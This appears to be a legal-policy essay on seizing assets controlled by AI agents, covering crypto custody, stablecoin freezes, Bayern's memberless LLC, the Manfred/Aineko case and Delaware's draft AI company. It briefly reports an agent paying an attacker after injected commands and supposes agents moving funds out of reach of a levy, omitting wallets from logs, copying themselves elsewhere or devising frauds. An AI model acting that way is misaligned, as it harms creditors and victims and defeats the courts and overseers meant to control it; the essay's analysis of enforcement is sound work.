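# Seizing assets controlled by AI agents: what the law allows and what enforcement can reach

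## What seizing an asset requires, and how an AI agent can control one

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and can act through tools, including tools that make payments. Some agents already trade cryptocurrency and pay websites for data, and at least one has held tokens worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. No legal system treats an AI as the owner of such assets. But if an agent's money comes from fraud, or the agent runs up a debt, a court, a tax office or perhaps the company that issued the tokens will want to freeze or take the money. Courts have centuries of practice taking assets from people and companies, but almost none taking them from software. Most of the useful evidence therefore comes from cases where a human controlled the assets, and only some features of those cases carry over to AI agents.

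### Owning an asset and controlling it

A legal person owns an asset when it has a right to the asset that courts will defend. A legal person is a human or an entity that the law allows to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Whoever can move an asset controls it, whether or not they own it. A thief driving a stolen car controls the car but doesn't own it. Conversely, a customer may own assets that a bank or a crypto exchange controls, as the former federal prosecutor Lenow (2025) points out in *What To Do If The Feds Freeze or Seize Your Crypto*.

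Software can control an asset because control requires only the ability to move it. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes some early mishaps. An agent called Lobstar Wilde sent tokens worth $450,000 instead of a $100 tip. Another agent, AIxbt, paid an attacker $100,000 in crypto after he slipped it commands. Both payments went through even though neither agent legally owned anything.

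Under American law, an AI agent fairly clearly cannot own property. In the U.S. Code's *Definitions* for electronic commerce, a "person" can be an individual, corporation, trust, partnership, limited liability company or other legal or commercial entity, but software is not listed. The D.C. Circuit touched on ownership in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), where Stephen Thaler had named a machine as the sole author of a work and the court held that copyright requires a human author. According to Skadden's *Appellate Court Affirms Human Authorship Requirement for Copyrighting AI-Generated Works* (2025), the court reasoned in part that the Copyright Act presupposes an author who can hold property, which a machine cannot do. The remark was incidental to a copyright ruling, but it is still good evidence that judges assume machines cannot own property.

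An Ohio bill would explicitly bar AI systems from owning property, holding a leadership position in a business or bearing liability, according to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025). The Ohio General Assembly's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood* listed the bill as still in a House committee in March 2026. Passing it would make it harder to put an agent formally in charge of a company, but it would not stop an agent that has a password from making payments, because the payer does not have to prove ownership of the money first.

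### Four routes to control

The most familiar way for an AI agent to control an asset is through a company. The company is a legal person that owns its bank account, and its managers decide what the account pays for. Subject to their duties to the company, the managers can leave those decisions to an agent and sign what it proposes. In a memberless LLC, a limited liability company with no remaining owners, the operating agreement could go further and give the decisions to software. A creditor or prosecutor can name a registered company in court papers whether people or software run it.

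Trusts and foundations work similarly but have no shareholders. A trustee holds property for beneficiaries or for a purpose, while a foundation holds its own property and its board spends the money on the aims in its charter. An agent is not a legal person, so it cannot be a beneficiary with rights a court would enforce. But the trust deed or charter can require the trustees or board to fund an agent's projects or follow its instructions, and the agent then directs the spending for as long as they comply.

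An AI agent can control an asset with less paperwork through a nominee, a person or entity that holds the asset in its own name for someone or something else. If a developer opens an account and pays out whatever her agent asks for, the money is legally hers. She owes the tax on it, her creditors can go after it, and she can go to prison if she keeps making the payments after a court orders her to stop.

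An agent can control money through a crypto wallet without a legal person as intermediary. Marino and Juels describe ready-made toolkits, such as AgentKit from the exchange Coinbase, that let an agent manage a wallet and publish programs on a blockchain. They add that an agent without a toolkit might build its own from public code libraries. Wu (2026) writes in *Where AI meets blockchain* that autonomous agents typically have their own wallets already, though most deployments set spending limits and a list of permitted actions. People can also combine a company with a wallet, so that the company owns coins only its agent can move.

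### What happens in a crypto transfer

Suppose an agent owes $100 for computing time and pays in crypto. A blockchain is a ledger, copied across many computers, that records the balance at each address but no names. Each address has a private key, a secret number that authorises transfers from it. The agent's software writes a message to move $100 from its address to the supplier's, signs it with the private key and broadcasts it. The computers on the network check that the signature fits the address and that the balance is large enough, then add the transfer to the ledger. They do not check who signed or whether the signer was a person. Nobody can then reverse the payment without an extraordinary rollback, which Marino and Juels note has happened at least once on the Ethereum blockchain.

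Who could have stopped that payment depends on who held the key and what kind of token it was. If the agent held the key itself, which is called self-custody, there was no exchange or custodian that a court could have ordered to stop the payment. In a custodial account, the exchange holds the key, so the agent can only log in and request a payment, which the exchange can refuse.

Stablecoins fall in between. A stablecoin is a token pegged to a currency, usually the dollar, and usually issued by a company. The token exists as entries in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that can hold and move crypto under fixed rules. The issuer can write a power to freeze an address into those rules. If the issuer freezes an agent's address, the contract rejects its transfers even when the agent holds its own key and signs correctly. Lenow notes that the GENIUS Act, the American stablecoin law of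 2025, requires issuers to develop the technology and procedures for such freezes. Bitcoin has no issuer that could freeze an address.

Wu finds that agents mainly use stablecoins, particularly USDC, as their medium of exchange because they need stable prices. This makes an agent's working balance easier to freeze, since the issuer can block it. Savings may be harder to freeze, because agents may hold them in bitcoin, which no issuer can block. Wu reports an experiment by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank that favours bitcoin, in which 36 language models made monetary choices across 9,000 scenarios. They picked stablecoins for payments 53% of the time and bitcoin as a long-term store of value 79% of the time. I would not rely on these figures, because the models were answering prompts with no money at stake.

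An agent that holds crypto also needs a way to spend it in the ordinary economy. An off-ramp is a service, usually an exchange, that turns crypto into bank money. Regulators concentrate on these services because they can make them identify their customers. Marino and Juels list ways around these checks: exchanges in lax jurisdictions, mixing services that make transactions harder to trace, and suppliers who accept stablecoins directly. If its computing provider accepts stablecoins, an agent with no other large expenses might never need a bank.

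### What a seizure needs

Freezing, seizure and forfeiture have separate legal meanings. A freeze stops an asset from moving without changing who owns it. Seizure takes the asset into official custody. In forfeiture, a court transfers ownership to the state, usually because the asset is linked to a crime. Lenow describes a fraud case in which the US Department of Justice seized over $200 million of the stablecoin USDT in 2025, after it had already been frozen. Against an AI agent, a freeze may achieve most of what enforcement needs, because it stops the agent from spending the money regardless of who owns it.

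Each of these steps needs a legal ground, usually crime, unpaid debt, unpaid tax or sanctions. An investigator who wants a court order must give a judge some evidence, normally in a sworn statement. Lenow also describes faster American procedures. In an emergency, criminal investigators can send a freeze letter to the firm holding the assets and go to court afterwards. Under sanctions, the government publishes names and known wallet addresses, and private firms block the assets. The absence of a human owner is not a ground in itself, so a prosecutor has no basis for acting against an agent that trades lawfully and pays its bills.

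The authorities also have to name somebody or something. An order against a person works because that person faces consequences for disobeying it. Breaching a British restraint order, which covers a suspect's assets anywhere in the world, is contempt of court. Skadden's 2022 guide to crypto seizures also describes an English order from that year that froze stolen digital artworks in two wallets, in a case against "persons unknown". That wording still assumes that the defendants are persons. Criminal forfeiture in the United States is stricter because it requires a convicted defendant with an interest in the property, so software cannot be the defendant.

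An in rem action proceeds against the asset itself. It requires no conviction or identified owner, only proof that the property was more likely than not linked to a crime. Federal agencies can forfeit crypto worth up to $500,000 without a judge if nobody files a valid claim to it, and an AI agent has no legal standing to file one. In theory, coins with no human owner could therefore be easier to forfeit than coins whose owner hires a lawyer.

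Finding the coins is often easier than seizing them, because most blockchains are public. Investigators follow the transfers from address to address, then subpoena the exchanges where the money reached a customer account. A federal appeals court held in *United States v. Gratkowski* in 2020 that they don't need a warrant for those exchange records. An agent's transfers leave the same trail as a person's. But the ledger doesn't show which addresses belong to agents, so an investigator may trace the money correctly without knowing that software is spending it.

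Last, someone or something must be able to move the asset, or at least block it. In an Irish drug case, the defendant had hidden his key in a fishing-rod box that his landlord threw away. The state had seized the wallets, then worth an estimated £45 million, but in 2022 the law firm Skadden still described the coins as unobtainable. British police succeeded in two other cases, finding one defendant's key in a search of his home and arresting another while he was using his computer. If an AI agent held the key, police would have to search a server, and success would depend on who ran it and whether that operator could read the key.

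### Who answers for an agent

For now, accountability under American law "generally runs to the humans and entities behind the agent", according to a 2026 summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, which concedes that much remains unsettled.

The rule is older than modern AI. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model statute that every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that can initiate an action or respond without review by an individual. The official comments treat such a program as a tool and attribute its acts to whoever uses it. Two programs can therefore form a binding contract even if "no individual was aware of" what they did, as the Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts*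 puts it. The U.S. Code's *General rule of validity* (2010), the federal counterpart, upholds such contracts if the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

The statute's drafters in 1999 foresaw programs that learn and act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts to adapt the definition. But they also defined a transaction as occurring between two or more persons. If one side has no person behind it, the act cannot be attributed to anyone under the statute, which arguably does not apply at all. Ordinary agency law has a related weakness. It makes a principal answer for what an agent does within its authority, but, as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, but They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* reports, it assumes human agents capable of intent and judgment.

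California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still contest causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was at fault. The section makes it harder to escape a lawsuit, but a victim must first find a defendant, and winning does not by itself give the victim access to the agent's wallet. A judgment against a developer lets the victim collect from the developer's property. A court can order the developer to surrender the agent's key if the developer has it, but if only the agent can use the key, the coins stay in the wallet.

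The executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), also targets people. It directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing existing criminal laws, including those on computer intrusion and wire fraud, against anyone who uses AI to break into computers or to further another crime during a break-in. It expressly covers using AI agents to take data unlawfully for a criminal purpose. The order creates no new offence or power to seize assets, and an investment scam run by an agent without any hacking would fall outside its priority.

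### Code with no human behind it

Avichal Garg, an investor at Electric Capital, asked a conference audience in 2026, "What happens if there's not a human behind it at all?" He meant "some piece of code that owns a wallet" and runs more code to make more money. He said he did not know how liability would work, and that you can switch an AI off but cannot punish it. CoinDesk reported his remarks in *Crypto wallets for AI agents are creating a new legal frontier* (2026).

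The code only controls the wallet, so "owns" is the wrong word, but the difficulty remains. Every rule about electronic agents depends on there being a person behind the agent, as do the California statute and the executive order. Wu reaches much the same conclusion from the regulator's side, arguing that existing rules can assign responsibility when a company deploys an agent but are hard to apply when an anonymous developer deploys one on decentralised infrastructure. There is a human behind that agent, but an investigator who cannot find them is hardly better off than one facing Garg's code.

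Garg asked who is liable, but seizing the money does not always require an answer. Prosecutors with evidence of a crime could bring a case against the coins themselves, and a stablecoin issuer could block the address without knowing who or what controlled it. Bitcoin is much harder to seize if only the agent can use the key, because the agent could keep spending it even after a court declared it forfeit to the state.

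## A company with no members: Bayern's design and the Manfred filing of 2026

A registered company is the easiest asset holder for a court to deal with, because it has a name, an address for legal papers and usually a bank account. It normally also has owners and managers whom the court can question, and punish if they disobey. In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019), the law professor Shawn Bayern argues that American law may already allow a company with no owners or managers.

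### Bayern's four steps

Bayern's design is a way to set up a memberless LLC. Lawyers call the owners of an LLC its members, and the members normally don't have to pay its debts. A private contract, the operating agreement, governs how the company makes decisions. The design has four steps:

1. A founder files the paperwork for an LLC with a state and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a piece of software decides, within any limits the agreement sets.
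3. The founder transfers to the LLC the machines that run the software and any intellectual property in it.
4. The founder withdraws, leaving the company with no members.

From then on the company owns the assets and the software decides what to do with them. If the software chooses to buy a warehouse, the LLC buys it and holds the title, and there is no member to overrule the choice. Bayern claims only that the software can in practice use a legal person's basic powers, and he leaves constitutional rights aside. The software need not be intelligent. A program that brokers cloud storage would qualify, as long as outsiders can verify its decisions.

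That condition could be a problem for today's agents. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so a supplier trying to hold the company to a deal would need a reliable log of the model's decisions. Lauren Scholz, a colleague of Bayern's, has argued more generally that contracts that defer to algorithms may be too indefinite to enforce. Bayern replies that courts enforce far vaguer agreements and that the founder can make this one as definite as necessary.

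The dispute is over the fourth step, while the first and third are uncontroversial. Everyone now accepts single-member LLCs, though lawyers once regarded the one-person company as a loophole. An LLC can plainly own machines and software.

### Whether the company survives its last member

Bayern's main critic, Matthew Scherer, argues that an LLC cannot continue once its last member has left. The answer depends largely on the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act (RULLCA), a model statute that several states have adopted in their own versions. Under section 701(a)(3), an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern's design works only if this is a default rule, which the operating agreement can override. Section 105(c) lists the rules that an agreement cannot change, and the 90-day rule isn't among them. The official comment to section 701 also supports Bayern, because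 it treats every trigger for dissolution as a default except dissolution by a court or by state officials. On this reading, the founder can write into the agreement that the company continues without members.

Scherer also relies on statutory definitions. New York's defines an LLC as "an unincorporated organization of one or more persons", which seems to exclude a company with no members. Bayern answers that the definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and that New York's section on dissolution lets some LLCs continue for a time after losing their last member. Virginia's statute supports Bayern more strongly, because it lets an LLC begin without members and sets no default deadline for replacing its last member. RULLCA also lets an LLC begin without members, so that lawyers can keep ready-made "shelf" companies for later use.

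Bayern has the stronger textual argument in Virginia and in states that follow RULLCA closely. His argument is weaker in New York, where the general rule is that a company dissolves as soon as it has no members. He also acknowledges that a shelf company waiting for its first owner is very different from an ownerless business that trades for years.

A judge might still find the result too strange to accept, whatever the wording. Bayern replies that a court would face the question only in a particular dispute. He imagines a robot whose LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that a robot runs the company and sue. Bayern asks what wrong they have suffered, and whether dissolving the company would mean that the seller gets the house back and also keeps the money. The example favours his design because the robot has hurt nobody.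 A judge hearing from defrauded investors would have a much better reason to dissolve the company.

Dissolution would also not end the company immediately. It begins a winding-up period, which can last years, during which the company still exists, holds property and can sue or defend lawsuits. Bayern thinks that even then an algorithm could run the company to wind it up.

Bayern needs only one state's courts to agree with him, because of the internal affairs doctrine. Courts apply the law of the state where a company was formed to questions about its internal governance, even when the company does business elsewhere. Section 106(1) of RULLCA contains this rule, and the Delaware Supreme Court called it "well established" in *VantagePoint v. Examen* in 2005. If Virginia accepts a memberless LLC, a court in Ohio should accept it too. But the doctrine covers only internal governance, so a Virginia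 company that cheats a customer in Ohio can still be sued there for fraud, and its lack of members is no defence.

### Members who cannot interfere

Bayern's fallback for courts that insist on members is to keep some but make them powerless. The simplest version leaves the founder in place as sole member. Bayern considers this fragile because a sole member can normally rewrite the operating agreement at any time and take the company's money. The founder can give up that power, because RULLCA lets an agreement require an outsider's approval, or the satisfaction of some condition, before anyone amends it. A founder who chose a condition that is very unlikely ever to occur would remain a member on paper but be unable to amend the agreement.

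Bayern's more elaborate version has 1,000 members, scattered strangers who are each paid a little to join. Any new business decision needs 990 of them to agree, and 20 have promised in advance to vote no. He thinks four sympathetic people would normally be enough if the agreement required their unanimous consent to interfere with the software. In another variant, the founder sets up two LLCs, makes each the sole member of the other and then withdraws from both, so that each company has a member but neither has a human one.

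A human with no control over the company would be less useful to a creditor than an ordinary owner. A court could question her about who set up the company and where it banks. It could also order her to make the company pay, but American courts generally don't hold people in contempt for failing to do something they can't do. If she had deliberately given up her control to defeat a creditor, a judge might be more willing to hold her in contempt.

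Outsiders also couldn't easily tell which version they were dealing with. Operating agreements are private, and Bayern points out that a promoter could file a false name for a member. He gives this as a reason courts couldn't stop the practice, but lying in official papers is an ordinary crime that prosecutors could charge.

### Competition between states

In *Algorithmic Entities*, UCLA law professor LoPucki (2018) accepts Bayern's reading of the law and finds it alarming. American states compete to sell company charters, and companies can choose where to form and move elsewhere later. A state that banned software from controlling companies would lose customers without ending the practice. LoPucki expects this competition to end in "no meaningful regulation at all". He also argues that closing the LLC route wouldn't be enough, because algorithms can lawfully control most other types of company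 in most countries.

If Ohio's pending ban on AI systems in business leadership became law, a founder could still form the company in Virginia. Delaware officials have proposed a new type of supervised company for AI agents to run, according to The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity*.

LoPucki also worries that most states cannot tell which companies have no human in charge, because they register companies without learning who controls them. Congress later passed the Corporate Transparency Act, which required many companies to report their owners to the US Treasury. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, which left much of the problem unsolved.

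Bayern's argument is strong against a ban on software-run companies but weaker as a prediction that nobody could take their assets. A creditor can empty a company's bank account without knowing who or what made its decisions. Competition between states also doesn't remove two identity checks. The federal tax office asks for a named person before it issues a company's tax number, and banks make their own inquiries. A company that held only crypto might avoid both checks, but the best-known agent to have formed a company reportedly dealt with both the tax office and a bank.

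### Manfred and Aineko LLC

On 1 May 2026 ClawBank, a project that sells financial tools for AI agents, announced that its agent Manfred had formed a company. JBizNews identifies the company as Aineko LLC, registered in Ohio. The agent also reportedly had a federally insured bank account, a crypto wallet, and an employer identification number, the tax number that the Internal Revenue Service issues to businesses. Justice Conder, the developer behind ClawBank, said that to ClawBank's knowledge no AI agent had done this before.

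Griffin (2026), in *ClawBank AI Manfred forms its own US corporation and gets bank account*, quotes Conder as saying that Manfred could already trade more than 30 cryptocurrencies, convert them into money in the bank account and move the money back into the wallet. Automated trading was still to come.

It is hard to judge how much of this Manfred did alone. ClawBank said the agent had formed the company without any direct instruction, but it had a commercial reason to say so, since the same post advertised company formation for other agents. When two incorporated ClawBank agents signed a contract over a logo in July, Conder told Unchained, "I gave them one goal: find another legal entity, and buy or sell something." A human had chosen the task and left the details to software. For anyone trying to seize the money, the names on the forms matter more than whether a human or an agent filled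 them in.

The published accounts disagree about those names. BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), a blog post from a firm that sells blockchain infrastructure, reports that no human signed the founding documents. Claw Times (2026) reports that American law permits such a filing if a human co-signs at the start. Neither includes a copy of the filing. A 2015 LexBlog post notes that Ohio doesn't require LLCs to disclose their owners publicly, so the public record might not reveal the owner anyway.

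### Who must have stood behind the filing

A business applies for its tax number on Form SS-4, where it must name a "responsible party". The State of Connecticut's *IRS Information* describes this as the person who can control the company and what happens to its money. The IRS manual requires the responsible party to be an individual with a valid Social Security number or individual taxpayer number. Another company doesn't qualify because companies can't have either number, as the law firm Nossaman explains in *EIN Kleine Komplikation*. A foreign responsible party doesn't need either number but must still be an individual.

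BlockEden.xyz reports that Manfred applied through the online portal and received its employer identification number in seconds. IRS guidance requires online applicants to give the responsible party's Social Security or taxpayer number, and anyone applying on a company's behalf to have an authorisation signed by the taxpayer. The paper application, *Form SS-4* (2025), has a space for a name, a title and a signature under penalty of perjury. Under Connecticut's guidance, the signatory must be an individual with authority to bind the company. Manfred could have typed the answers, but it could not truthfully have named itself as the responsible party or served as the authorised signatory.

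So if ClawBank followed the rules, a human was the responsible party and a human authorised the application. In his published statements, Conder does not say who filled either role or who the LLC's member is. He is the obvious candidate for all three roles because he built the agent and his firm, Fraction Software LLC, is in Kent, Ohio, the state where Aineko was registered. The firm could be the member, since one LLC may own another, but it could not be the responsible party. This is an inference, and someone else may have signed.

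ClawBank's wording also suggests that the company has an ordinary owner. In a statement quoted by BlockEden.xyz, ClawBank said that the company operates within existing American law, "with ownership and tax rules still applying where required". BlockEden.xyz describes the company as a single-member LLC. Claw Times reports that the LLC belongs to the agent, which cannot be right, since software cannot own a share in a company. Conder has not reported that Aineko's last member has withdrawn, which is the step that would make it a Bayern company.

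The IRS does not let nominees apply, whom it defines as people with limited authority during a company's formation and little or no control over its assets. If Conder can switch Manfred off or redirect its spending, he probably has enough control to be the responsible party. If he had really handed everything to the software, he would look more like a nominee, and the application would have been improper. A valid application therefore needs a human in control, which is hard to reconcile with ClawBank calling Manfred's business a "zero-human company".

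The bank account also leads to a person. ClawBank relies on outside providers for account creation and compliance, according to ZippFeed. None of the reports names the bank, but banks and payments firms usually require a company to identify the people behind it. Chase asks an LLC for a document listing its current members or managers, and the payments firm Increase requires checks on the customer's identity and on the people who ultimately own the business. According to JBizNews, Manfred's manifesto, published in April, mentioned a bank account before the agent registered the Ohio company. If that order is right, the account must at first have belonged to somebody else.

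A comparable service, Clawprint, discloses more about its arrangement. According to its listing on the software directory ClawHub, a human "sponsor" is the legal owner, supplies a Social Security number and passes the identity check, while the operating agreement delegates the running of the business to the agent. ClawHub has flagged the listing for suspicious patterns, so it is poor evidence that the service works. But the listing shows one way an agent could run a company within the identity rules, and Aineko may well have a similar structure.

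Bayern's fourth step would be hard to reconcile with the tax rules. The IRS's *Instructions for Form SS-4* (2025) require a company to report a change of responsible party within 60 days. Once the founder has withdrawn and given up control, the company may have no individual left to report. It would either break the rule or leave the founder's name on file. That would give an investigator someone to interview, though it wouldn't by itself make the founder liable for the company's debts.

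### Collecting from a company run by software

Suppose Aineko LLC owed a supplier $50,000 and didn't pay. The supplier would sue the LLC by name and deliver the papers to its registered agent, the person or firm that receives legal documents for a company. The term has nothing to do with AI agents. Prosecutors do the same, and the Ohio Attorney General's *State of Ohio ex rel. Attorney General Dave Yost v. Jeffery Asherbranner* (2022) lists one defendant in care of a commercial registered agent in Akron. Serving the registered agent would work equally well against a company with no members. If the agent quit because nobody had paid its fee, many states would let the supplier serve a state official instead.

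A large number of companies does not prevent a lawsuit either. The Colorado Attorney General (2026) named a very long list of them in a single case. Enforcers have even sued a DAO, a group run through smart contracts and token votes, and a registered LLC is easier to sue than a DAO.

If nobody answers the suit, the supplier can ask for a default judgment. Bayern recognises this as a weakness of his design. An autonomous company must be able to hire a lawyer when sued, or anyone could win a judgment against it unopposed. He suggests that the founder put a lawyer on retainer from the start. The absence of humans therefore makes it easier to win a case against the company, but the winner still has to collect the money.

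The supplier's next step would be a bank levy, which obliges the bank to hand over money from the company's account. The bank obeys because it is a legal person with a licence and assets to lose. It doesn't need the software's consent, and the levy works whether or not the company has a member. But the supplier has to find the account before the money leaves. Manfred can reportedly move funds from the bank to its wallet, and if it did so in response to the lawsuit, the account might be empty by the time of the levy. A court order freezing the account would help, if the supplier could persuade a judge to grant it before the trial.

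A levy on a bank doesn't reach coins in self-custody, and Claw Times describes Manfred's wallet as self-custodial. The supplier could instead sue whoever received the company's money. In an Ohio appeal decided in 2020, which Midpage summarises, contractors held judgments against an LLC, including $60,143.25 in legal fees. The dispute was over four transfers, among them $100,000 to the LLC's sole member and $123,690 to a related company. Creditors can do this when the money has gone to someone they can identify and sue. If an agent sent coins to an address it alone controlled, there would be no recipient to sue, although the coins might still legally belong to the company.

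A receiver would be more useful. A court appoints a receiver to take charge of a company's property and sometimes to sell it and pay the creditors. In 2008, for example, a county court appointed Christopher Niekamp, a lawyer at the Ohio firm Buckingham, Doolittle & Burroughs, as receiver over 18 homes, according to the firm. Appointing a receiver would put a human in charge of a company that had none. The receiver could instruct the bank, cancel contracts and demand the company's data from its hosting provider.

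Bayern's third step would help the receiver, because it makes the machines and software part of the company's property. A receiver could take possession of the server and search it for the wallet's private key. The agent would in effect be an asset under the receiver's control. The receiver could still fail to secure the wallet if the server were abroad, the agent had copied itself elsewhere, or the hardware prevented anyone from reading the key.

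It is harder to get a court to dissolve a company with no members, because only a member can bring the usual action for breaking a deadlock. State officials can still dissolve the company themselves, and an operating agreement cannot remove that power. Neither kind of dissolution moves coins out of the company's wallet. The company would lose its right to carry on ordinary business, and its bank might close its account, but software with the wallet's private key could keep making payments.

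Bayern also describes a pair of LLCs that own each other. A creditor of the first LLC can ask for a charging order, which diverts to the creditor whatever that LLC would receive as a member of the second. A federal court in Ohio granted such orders against two companies in *JobsOhio v. EmKey Energy, LLC*. But the creditor of the first LLC gets paid only when the second LLC distributes money to its members. If software ran both LLCs and never made a distribution, the charging order would produce nothing. The creditor would do better to look for property the first LLC holds in its own name.

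An LLC, unlike software, can be a criminal defendant, so incorporation removes one obstacle to criminal forfeiture. But fraud requires intent, and prosecutors normally prove a company's intent through the people who acted for it. Bayern acknowledges that memberless companies might therefore make fraud harder to police, and he leaves the problem open. Until courts settle it, prosecutors would have an easier case against a human who set the agent up to cheat people than against a company whose software devised the scheme itself.

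Piercing the liability shield is the remedy that depends most on a human owner. A court that pierces the shield makes an owner pay the company's debts, usually because the owner treated the company's money as their own or used the company to commit a wrong. In *State of Ohio v. Aaron Michael Jones* (2022), the Ohio Attorney General sued Jones as an "actual or de facto owner", officer or member of more than a dozen connected companies. If Conder owned or controlled Aineko, a creditor could try something similar, though having an agent run the business would not be enough on its own to make him pay.

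If a company really has no members and no human in control, a creditor cannot pierce the veil because there is nobody behind it to hold liable. A court also has nobody to threaten with contempt until a receiver takes over. A creditor could still sue the founder for something the founder did personally, such as building an agent that was likely to defraud people. California's bar on blaming an AI's autonomy would help in that suit, but it would not help a supplier with an ordinary unpaid bill, who could collect only from the company's own property.

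## Companies designed for AI agents: the Delaware and Argentine proposals

An ordinary LLC can already put software in charge of its business, and a creditor may then find nobody behind the company and little money in it. Officials in Delaware and Argentina have drafted new kinds of company for AI agents that would still involve some humans or an ordinary company. Supporters argue that these companies would give victims someone to sue and property to collect from. How much they would help depends on the details of each draft and on whether people with something to hide would register.

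### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

In July 2025 Delaware's governor signed the General Assembly's *HJR 7* (2025), a resolution directing the state's AI Commission to design a regulatory sandbox for AI agents. There, firms test products under supervision while the state waives some of its rules. That work led to a General Assembly draft bill dated 2 June 2026, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), which would create the artificial intelligence company (AIC).

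Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, promoted the plan in *Fortune* that July with John Nay, whose company Norm Ai is leading work on the framework. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes a company that an AI agent manages from day to day. The company would own the property, owe the debts and appear in court, and the agent would own nothing.

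Every AIC must have exactly one member. An AIC that loses its member dissolves, even if its operating agreement says otherwise. A founder therefore couldn't withdraw and leave the software in charge, which Bayern's design requires. One AIC also can't be the member of another, so two AICs couldn't own each other.

The member would be an organisation, however. The draft's company rules would allow an individual member, but only organisations can apply to join the sandbox, and the applicant becomes the member. A creditor who looked behind the AIC would find another Delaware entity, usually with limited liability of its own. The member must give the AIC's registered agent the name of a human representative, and both the member and the representative consent to the jurisdiction of Delaware's courts, so a judge would at least have a person to question.

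### Capital and the liability shield

The capital rule would probably help a creditor more. An AIC must hold a minimum amount of cash or cash equivalents, set by the Secretary of State, and its total assets must exceed its debts by more than that amount. Bank balances and short-term securities count towards the cash minimum, but stablecoins probably don't. In April the investor Mark Cuban called for a state to let anyone form a company with an AI agent and a stablecoin, and Governor Matt Meyer replied "On it!", according to Spotlight Delaware. Under the draft, such a company would still need a conventional reserve, which a court could order a bank to hand over.

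Nothing stops the agent from moving that reserve, though. Suppose the minimum is $200,000, an AIC owes a supplier $50,000, and the agent moves the whole bank balance into a crypto wallet that only it can use. The supplier can't take the coins, but the draft obliges the member to restore the missing cash and lets a creditor enforce that duty on the company's behalf. A creditor of an ordinary LLC normally has no such claim against its members. The supplier would be wise to ask for a freeze or a receiver at the same time, because the new money would go into the company, where the agent could move it again.

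Under a literal reading of the duty, if victims of a fraud won $5 million from the AIC, the member would have to add enough money to lift the company's assets back above its debts. But another section provides that the member is not liable for the company's debts, directly or indirectly, merely for being its member. A court would have to decide which rule prevails.

Commentators disagree about how strong the shield is. The Berkeley law professor Andrew Baker thinks it looks too generous, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, reports that Ann Lipton, writing on the Business Law Prof Blog, doubts that it would protect owners as intended. The duty to add capital gives some support to Lipton's doubt, but if courts read that duty narrowly, Baker's concern is more serious.

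The shield does not protect a member that used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or that allowed business it knew or should have known was outside the company's stated purpose. These exceptions would not cover a fraud that the agent devises by itself. If an AIC exists to resell concert tickets and its agent starts selling fake ones, the member hasn't used the company for fraud, and selling tickets is within the company's purpose. The buyers would have to rely on the company's capital for compensation.

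### Logs, disclosures and the power to stop an agent

The agent must record everything it does in a signed log, and the member must keep the log for at least two years after the test ends. An investigator could use a complete log to identify the company's crypto addresses, which a public blockchain doesn't show. But the agent writes the log, so it could hide money by leaving out a wallet. State officials can inspect the log and pass it to federal agencies. The state's copies are exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law, so a private creditor would have to get the log from the company during a lawsuit.

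The draft would also make fraud easier to prove. It presumes that the AIC knows whatever its agent knows or can derive from its training, and that the agent intended the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its acts. These presumptions would let a cheated customer prove the company's intent without finding a human culprit or explaining what happened inside a language model. The presumptions would help most in civil suits under Delaware law, because a federal prosecutor would still have to prove intent by federal standards.

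Before dealing with anyone, an AIC must disclose its member's name and contact details, its registration number, the liability shield, the date the test ends and where to complain. A customer would then know whom to sue. The disclosure would not help a stranger whose computer the agent breaks into, because the stranger never dealt with the company.

The draft also defines a counterparty as an entity and excludes individuals. This may be an accident, since the draft mentions consumer complaints elsewhere. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, describes Andon Market, a San Francisco shop where an AI agent called Luna sets prices and hires staff. On a literal reading of the draft, an AIC running such a shop couldn't sell to walk-in customers during the test.

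The Secretary of State or a designee could suspend a test immediately, on reasonable grounds, and order the AIC to dissolve. Each applicant must swear that it can terminate its agent. Terminating the agent would stop further harm but could make the money harder to recover. If the agent holds the only usable copy of a private key, no one could move the coins after it is switched off. The draft doesn't require the member to keep a copy of the key, although a short amendment could add that.

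Creditors can also ask Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in company disputes, to dissolve an AIC that is short of capital or acting unlawfully. The court could appoint a receiver, who would have to pay the creditors before the member received anything.

An AIC may pursue any lawful purpose except banking, so it would have to keep its deposits at someone else's bank, where a creditor could levy them. It could still trade crypto with its own money or hold coins in self-custody, unless the committee that admits firms to the sandbox forbids it.

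The sandbox would close 30 months after it opened, and no single test could last longer than 24 months. These limits give a misbehaving agent less time to accumulate assets, but they create difficulties for claims that are slow to emerge. The sandbox could open as late as six months after enactment, and the act expires 36 months after enactment, so the rules for winding up AICs could lapse on the day the sandbox closes. Courts would probably let existing claims continue, but a victim who discovered a fraud in the fortieth month might first have to argue about which law applied.

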